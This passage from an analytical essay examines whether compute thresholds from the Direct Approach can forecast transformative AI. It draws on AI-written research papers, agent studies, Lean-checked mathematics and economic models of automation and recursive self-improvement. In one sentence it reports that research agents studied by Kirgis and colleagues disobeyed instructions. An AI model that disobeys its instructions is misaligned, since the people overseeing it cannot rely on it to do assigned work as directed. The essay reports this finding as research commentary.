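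Lu and colleagues submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers the workshop reviewed were machine-written, but not which ones. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold, and the organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it. The researchers withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand. The other two fell short.

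People were more involved in this than early reports suggested. The Decoder's *AI generated paper passes peer review before planned withdrawal* reported that human researchers had only provided the topic and selected the most promising papers. According to Lu and colleagues, the researchers selected the most promising outputs at every stage, checking among other things that the code ran and implemented the idea correctly. They did not edit the papers. Lu and colleagues argue that without this filtering the system would have produced the same three papers among many others, at a higher total cost. That is true, but if the system can't tell which of its papers are worth submitting, a scientist still has to choose them.

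The workshop's standard was also low, with 70 percent of submissions accepted, compared with 32 percent at the main conference. If each of the three papers independently had a 70 percent chance of acceptance, one or none would be accepted about 22 percent of the time. The result therefore can't show whether the system's selected papers were as good as a typical workshop submission or clearly worse. Lu and colleagues reviewed the papers themselves and concluded that one was good enough for a workshop and none for the main conference. Common faults in the system's work included undeveloped ideas, incorrect implementations and inaccurate citations.

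They also report that the system's papers improved with newer language models and with more run-time compute per paper, so again the underlying model's training FLOP does not determine the quality of the research. But the quality scores came from an automated reviewer, which recommended accepting 52 percent of the papers the conference had rejected in 2025, compared with 17 percent for human reviewers in an earlier experiment at another conference. Scores from a reviewer that accepts so many weak papers are better evidence that the writing and presentation improved than that the science did.

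The system ran real experiments and reported their negative result, so the accepted paper has more than the outward form of research. But it does not show expert competence, given the human filtering and the modest standard. The reviewers were asked to rate the papers, not to identify who wrote them, and could have recognised a paper as machine-written and still given it a 7. Their scores therefore do not give a k-performance.

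### Agents on unpublished questions

Kirgis and colleagues set a harder test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They took research questions from two unpublished submissions to NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference. The answers could not be in a model's training data or on the web, so a model could not just recall known findings. The team gave the questions to AI agents, which are language models that can run programs and work through long tasks without supervision. The software around the models was general-purpose and not tuned to the questions. The researchers who wrote the submissions then reviewed the agents' papers.

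The agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both papers. Another run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, gave a similar result. Kirgis and colleagues read the full records of the agents' work to learn why they had failed, and found that the agents disobeyed instructions and repeated certain kinds of mistakes.

Of the published cases, this one comes closest to having the form of a paper without the research. The programs ran and the manuscript was complete, but specialists would not accept the result. Two questions are a small sample, and people who have worked on a question for months may favour their own way of answering it. The reviews still support one premise of the Direct Approach, that a well-informed reader can recognise inadequate research from the paper. They also suggest that an experiment to measure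 k-performance should recruit readers who have worked on the same question, because a reader with only general knowledge of the field would probably miss more and so have a higher slowdown factor.

### Mathematics that a computer can check

Mathematics provides the best evidence of competence that does not depend on resembling people. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes OpenAI's release in October 2026 of 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. OpenAI says the results without such proofs could contain errors.

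A theorem with a Lean proof is true even if a judge could tell within a paragraph that a machine wrote the manuscript. These manuscripts show that a model can be competent without being indistinguishable from a human, which Barnett and Besiroglu could illustrate only with games. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but specialists have to judge whether that statement means what the manuscript claims and whether the result is worth having. Until specialists or a Lean proof confirm the remaining manuscripts, their arguments could look like mathematics without being sound.

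OpenAI's results also can't be placed on the Direct Approach's curve. That would require knowing the model's training compute and how much reasoning went into each manuscript, including the failed attempts. Solving 722 problems out of 1,000 would be a very different achievement from solving 722 out of a million.

### An upper bound after early success

None of this refutes the method as a soft upper bound, which allows for transformative AI to be trained with less compute. To refute it, someone would have to find a model that experts can't tell from a scientist over the required length but that can't do the research, or a model that experts still identify quickly even though its training compute exceeded the threshold. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study are not a counterexample of the first kind, because expert readers rejected their papers, and no developer is known to have trained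 a model with enough compute to test the second. With the refitted constants and a slowdown factor of 50, even the threshold for a single paper is about 500 times Grok 4's estimated training compute.

Early success counts against Epoch's view that the bound is unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high. That view should still apply to reasoning models, because they also generate one token at a time. If a model with Grok 4's compute could do research as well as scientists, the single-paper threshold would be 2.7 orders of magnitude too high, about what Epoch allowed for. The threshold at the staff's median guesses would be 5.7 orders too high with the refitted constants and 8.4 with the original ones. The AI Scientist and the agents on the NeurIPS questions fall well short of scientists' performance. The Lean-checked mathematics may match it in one subject, but nobody outside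 OpenAI knows how much compute it took.

Reinforcement learning has reduced the method's usefulness more than it has undermined its logic. Barnett and Besiroglu wanted to narrow their estimate with experiments on existing models, but pretraining loss no longer predicts how the most capable of those models write. Researchers could still measure the slowdown factor with models that have had only pretraining, but the result would apply to systems that few people use for research. A forecast based on the compute threshold can also be too late, because reinforcement learning can reach the same ability with less compute, and the formula doesn't estimate how much less.

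Epoch AI treats the absence of transformative AI so far as evidence against low training-compute thresholds. This evidence is weaker than Epoch AI assumes if a model can already do valuable research, but only at a run-time cost that nobody has been willing to pay. However, Epoch AI's estimate of falling costs implies that cost would be an obstacle to any given ability for only a few years.

The threshold remains most relevant to research that a computer can't score. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check an answer at once, as in mathematics and coding. In cell biology, no program can immediately check whether a proposed mechanism is correct. In fields like this, developers may have to rely more on imitation, and the Direct Approach estimates the compute needed for imitation. The threshold may become less relevant even in these fields. Lu and colleagues suggest extending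 their system to fields where machines can run the experiments, such as chemistry in automated laboratories, and those experiments could also supply the scores for reinforcement learning.

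## Whether automating research is what makes AI transformative

Under the Direct Approach, a model that does research as well as scientists do counts as transformative AI. Barnett himself found this assumption questionable. By May 2023 he had published a broader account of AI's future, in which the transformation comes from automating all kinds of labour.

### Barnett's case for labour in general

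In Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, Barnett argues that if AI could do most of the important tasks in the economy, growth would become at least ten times faster. Doubling workers, tools and buildings should roughly double output, and more workers also have more ideas, which any number of people can use at once, so output more than doubles. Barnett thinks this process sped up growth for much of history, until birth rates fell. AI could restart it, since factories can make chips much faster than parents can raise children, and copying software is very cheap.

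He also calculates how growth could accelerate without new ideas. A human brain performs about $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, so at $4 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP per dollar, an hour of that computation costs about $9. If software used the computation as productively as a brain does, reinvesting about 45 percent of output in hardware would raise economic growth above 30 percent a year.

Barnett's definition of transformative AI in this essay does not mention research. He dates its arrival to the first year in which world output or energy use is more than 30 percent above its previous peak, or fewer than a billion people remain alive. He defines the compute requirement as the size of the largest training run in the year before. His central estimate of $10^{32}$ FLOP is therefore an estimate of that run's size, not of the compute needed to train a model that can write papers, although he used the Direct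 Approach as evidence for it. If companies took two years to put a capable enough model to work, the largest run would keep growing in the meantime. In Epoch's model, it grows about eightfold a year in effective FLOP while spending is growing fast, so the delay would add 1.8 orders of magnitude to the requirement.

The slow progress of robotics made Barnett less confident in early dates, because most work has a physical component. Still, people could do nearly 40 percent of US jobs remotely, and he thought automating purely intellectual tasks might increase growth many times over. Whether it would depends on how easily the economy can expand without more physical work. If every product required remote and on-site work in fixed proportions, automating the remote 40 percent of jobs would free those workers for on-site jobs, and output would rise once, by at most about two thirds.

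### How much growth comes from research

Barnett and Ege Erdil developed the argument in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They accept that a technology that could do all research and development (R&D) but nothing else would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. But they expect most of AI's economic value to come from other work, even after AI can do research.

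Erdil and Barnett's main evidence is US growth from 1988 to 2022, when labour productivity rose by about 1.9 percent a year. About half of that came from giving workers more capital, such as machinery. Total factor productivity, the part that additional labour and capital do not explain, grew by about 0.8 percent a year. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes 0.2 percentage points of this to private R&D. Public R&D is about a quarter of all R&D but has wider benefits, so Erdil and Barnett credit it with another 0.2 points. The two add up to 0.4 points, about a fifth of labour productivity growth. They attribute much of the rest to better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

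Erdil and Barnett also compare elasticities, which measure how much output rises when an input rises by 1 percent. They estimate an elasticity of about 0.6 for labour and 0.12 for R&D. Doubling labour would therefore raise output by 52 percent, while doubling R&D would raise it by 9 percent. If R&D caused all growth in total factor productivity, which they consider unsupported, its elasticity would be about 0.3, and doubling R&D would raise output by 23 percent.

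On these figures, broad automation would raise output more than automating research if AI labour is plentiful, but not if it is scarce. If developers could supply AI labour equal to 5 percent of the existing workforce, spreading it across the economy would raise output by about 3 percent. The US spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour, so the same AI workers could instead double the research workforce. That would eventually raise output by up to 9 percent, though by less if laboratories and equipment did not also expand.

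Companies may still prefer other uses, because most of the benefit of R&D goes to people outside the company that pays for it. But *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?*, a reply to Erdil and Barnett, argues that competition between countries will probably push governments to automate research on AI, chips and weapons first, to gain power rather than raise living standards.

The Direct Approach requires only that automating research be enough to transform the economy, even if research isn't the largest source of growth. Whether a few extra percentage points of annual growth are enough depends on the definition of transformative AI. An economy that grows by 5 percent a year doubles in 14 years, compared with 35 years at 2 percent. Growth of 5 percent might satisfy Karnofsky's comparison with the industrial revolution, but it is far below the 30 percent in Barnett's definition.

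### Research as one of the harder jobs

Erdil and Barnett's other argument is about the order in which AI will take over jobs. They looked up medical scientists in O*NET, a survey of what people do in each occupation, and judged which of the 14 listed tasks require only abstract reasoning, which for them includes writing and coding. They counted six such tasks, only one of which was among the five most important. The most important task was handling toxic materials safely. Writing and publishing articles, which the Direct Approach uses to represent the whole job, ranked ninth, with the same importance score as applying for grants.

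They then had GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations by whether they require only reasoning, complex computer use or a person to be present. They concluded that much of research involves handling physical objects or working independently on long projects. They expect AI to have automated many more routine jobs by the time it can do all of that.

The labels are debatable. Erdil and Barnett classed "plan and direct studies" as requiring more than reasoning, but a model might plan a study and have technicians carry it out. O*NET's importance scores also don't show which tasks limit the pace of discovery. The evidence is stronger against full automation of research than against partial automation, in which a model does the thinking and people do the laboratory work.

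If ordinary jobs are easier to automate than research, transformative AI may require less compute than the paper-length threshold. The threshold would still be a valid upper bound, but a looser one. With the refitted scaling law and a slowdown factor of 50, a model needs $10^{29.4}$ FLOP to pass as human over the length of a 5,600-token paper, but only $10^{25.2}$ FLOP over 1,000 tokens, about the length of a long email. By that calculation, GPT-4 could pass as human over the length of a long email in 2023, yet it did not transform the economy. A short text is a poor stand-in for a job, since even an office worker who writes only emails has to remember months of earlier decisions.

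Jobs also require skills that a text model's loss does not measure. Erdil and Barnett list using software, coordinating with colleagues, understanding images and staying on course through a long project. A model could reach the FLOP threshold for writing papers without acquiring these skills, so the threshold could also be too low for broad automation.

In his 2023 framework, Barnett suggested correcting for the simplicity of internet text by adding, for example, two orders of magnitude to the compute estimate. He thought this was reasonable because the exponents of scaling laws seem similar across kinds of data, even though the other constants differ. But more compute cannot always replace missing data. Barnett calls this problem a "transfer gap", which determines how much training on plentiful data can help with another task. He thought the gap was small between language tasks but possibly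 large between simulated and real robots. If it is large, developers need more data from real robots, and a threshold stated only in FLOP doesn't include the time needed to collect that data.

### A feedback loop in AI research

AI research could be an exception to Erdil and Barnett's argument. If models could do the work of AI researchers, they could find better algorithms, which would produce better models, which could do still more research. Barnett thought in 2023 that AI would speed up technology in general but that one system was unlikely to race ahead of the rest of the world.

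*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?* gives several reasons why developers may automate AI research early. AI researchers are expensive, so even a costly automated researcher could pay for itself. AI companies know the work well and have records of it to train on. Few rules require a human to do particular tasks in the field. Research also depends on its best ideas, so a model that is often wrong may still be useful, whereas a surgeon has to be reliable. The failures of current research agents therefore matter less, but someone still has to recognise the good ideas, as people did for The AI Scientist.

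Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model research sectors that make each other more productive. Automated research also raises output, which pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, they fully automate software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. Growth then accelerates to a singularity, where the model's output becomes infinite, within six years. No real economy can produce infinite output, so the result is better read as a sign of very fast growth before some physical limit applies.

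Their simulation shows that broad automation doesn't have to come first. But it starts with software research fully automated, a stronger condition than writing papers that experts can't identify as machine-written. Trammell and Korinek, two economists who reviewed the literature on full automation, reach a conclusion closer to Erdil and Barnett's. They find that automating production alone would dramatically raise growth, while automating R&D would speed up the transformation but might not cause it on its own.

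### Limits from compute and experiments

A shortage of computing power could stop the feedback loop, because AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its R&D compute in 2024 on experiments and 10 percent on final training runs. Erdil and Barnett observe that AI has had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress of the fields they have studied, with each growing three- to fourfold a year. They take this as a sign that experiments matter, though it doesn't show whether more researchers could replace the experiments.

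Economists often describe such a limit with a formula in which two inputs partly substitute for each other. If $X$ is experimental compute and $W$ is research labour, both equal to 1 today, and the two have equal weight, the pace of progress is

$$P = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}W^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

A negative $\rho$ means that neither input can fully replace the other. If compute is fixed and labour grows without limit, the pace approaches $2^{-1/\rho}$ times today's. For $\rho = -0.2$ this limit is 32, close to the figure of about 30 in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*. Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate for labour and capital in US manufacturing that corresponds to $\rho = -0.43$, which gives a limit of only five.

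Even a fivefold speed-up in algorithmic progress would matter for the Direct Approach. With the refitted scaling law, the threshold at the staff's median guesses is three orders of magnitude above the one for a single paper. At the rate of algorithmic progress in Epoch's model, better algorithms alone would close that gap in 11 years. At five times that rate, they would close it in a little over two years, and at 30 times, in about four months. If a model at the lower threshold could automate AI research, the higher threshold would delay transformation much less than its size suggests.

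These times assume that progress stays at its ceiling, which requires a vast supply of research labour that does not duplicate its own work. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, notes that two identical factories make twice as many goods as one, but two teams that write the same paper produce only one new result. Copies of a single model may be especially prone to duplicating work. Cheng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning narrowed the range of strategies a model tried, which suggests this, though they tested individual questions, not research programmes.

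Nobody has a good estimate of $\rho$ for AI research. Erdil and Barnett argue that if labour alone were enough, the gradual automation of programming should already have sped up science dramatically. A commenter on *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?* replied that automated coding had only recently become very good and that organisations had not yet adapted to it. The manufacturing estimate is weak evidence too, because factories and AI laboratories use labour and capital in very different ways.

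### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

Tom Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong the loop would have to be in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Their test is whether AI progress would keep accelerating if human labour, compute and other outside inputs stopped growing. The condition is

$$\text{return to research} \times \text{research gain per unit of capability} \times \text{capability gain from better algorithms} > 1$$

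Each term is an elasticity. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research by comparing the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, which gives a return of 1. Research effort therefore has to double with each doubling of efficiency for algorithms to keep improving at the same rate.

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures a model's capability by combining many benchmarks into one score. On past trends, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises that score by about 4.5 points. For the loop in which AI speeds up AI research to sustain itself, a 4.5-point gain has to double research productivity, or raise it by about 15 percent per point.

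Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain is at most about 9 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. Anthropic staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which is a gain of 9 percent per point, compounded over 16 points. To meet the condition, their productivity would have had to increase nearly twelvefold over the same period.

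The fourfold figure is the staff's own estimate, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, surveyed technical workers in 2026, who reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. That would amount to 2 to 4 percent per point. Research also doesn't speed up as much as the staff do, because experiments still take compute.

The required 15 percent is also uncertain. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Epoch's newsletter estimates, while research effort triples, the return to research becomes 2.1 and the required gain falls to about 7 percent per point. The fourfold estimate would then be high enough to sustain the loop, but METR's survey results would be too low. An average since early 2025 can also understate a recent increase. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by models had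 grown 100-fold in six months.

So the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet, but it appears to be getting stronger. When METR asked forecasters in August 2025 whether growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, the median expert gave it a 20 percent chance and the median superforecaster 8 percent.

Even a self-sustaining loop might not transform the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. AI might improve rapidly at work that a program can check, but slowly at messier work. Better algorithms might then improve the broad abilities only slightly, especially if those depend on scarce data.

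Acceleration could also be brief. Suppose training a model involves two steps, each using half the compute, and AI can improve only the second. Even if the second step eventually needed no compute, training would be only twice as efficient. Further progress would then depend on the step that AI cannot improve.

These limits probably differ between fields. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) proposes linking AI benchmarks to the opportunities for faster progress in each field. A single threshold for scientific papers applies equally to a mathematical proof and a drug trial, even though only the trial has to wait for patients.

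### Forecasts with other reference tasks

Davidson's 2023 takeoff model forecasts the automation of work throughout the economy. It takes the compute needed for full automation as an input. In the model, AI that has automated only some tasks already speeds up the growth of available compute. According to Barnett, the default settings gave full automation in about 2040, or 2053 without the effects of partial automation.

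The strength of the feedback can matter about as much as the threshold. The reader who got dates of 2029 and 2044 from thresholds of $10^{30}$ and $10^{35}$ FLOP also doubled the model's returns to software research, to match recent data better, and the dates became 2027 and 2033. Doubling the returns moved the date for the higher threshold 11 years earlier, compared with 15 years for lowering that threshold to $10^{30}$ FLOP with the original returns.

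Epoch's later model, *GATE* (2025), also represents automation as gradual. Investment buys compute, which developers use to train and run AI systems that automate more tasks, and the extra output pays for further investment. Users can change the amount of compute that full automation requires, so this amount is an assumption of the model rather than a result. Erdil discussed GATE in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *How close are we to AGI?*, which also covered what evolution and the brain's efficiency imply about the compute needed for artificial general intelligence, the comparisons that the Direct Approach was meant to replace.

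Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* reports that investment in compute could exceed 10 percent of world output, about 50 times the level then, before AI produces much value. The 2023 interactive model's median limit for a single training run is 0.14 percent. The two percentages measure different things, but if investment on that scale raised the limit for one run tenfold, the simplified calculation would reach a threshold of $10^{35}$ FLOP about two years earlier. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) contrasts this view with that of the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2 percent to US output over ten years.

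Other forecasters replace text length with working time. METR's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for a task that a model has a 50 percent chance of completing. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, although a correction in March reduced recent values by up to 20 percent. *Time Horizon 1.1* also found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, while Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) puts the doubling time at about four months.

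In May, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and said that METR's test tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. Reaching 1,000 hours, about half a working year, would take six more doublings, which is 18 months at the faster rate or two years at the slower one. This extrapolation starts where the measurements stop being reliable, and a model that fails half of its 1,000-hour tasks would need close supervision.

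When a short equation takes a year to find, working time is a better measure of the task than text length. But a forecaster still has to decide how many hours of work would make a model transformative, just as Epoch's staff had to guess how many tokens would. The trend also follows calendar dates instead of training compute, so it gives no FLOP threshold and could change if spending on compute slowed.

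| Forecast | Reference task | Where the compute requirement comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Approach | Writing scientific papers that experts can't tell from scientists' | Scaling law, slowdown factor and required length |
| Barnett's 2023 framework | Labour in general, judged by its effect on world output or energy use | Barnett's judgement, informed by the Direct Approach |
| Davidson's takeoff model | Full automation of work, reached gradually | Chosen by the user |
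| GATE | All tasks that people do, automated gradually | An adjustable input |
| METR's time horizon | Tasks of a given length in human working time | None |

Davidson's model and GATE both take as an input the compute required for full automation. A forecaster could enter the Direct Approach's threshold there, but that paper-length threshold may be too high for much office work and doesn't cover physical work. In a model of gradual automation, it would make more sense to use the threshold as the point at which AI can take over the written and analytical parts of research, and to estimate the requirements for other tasks separately.
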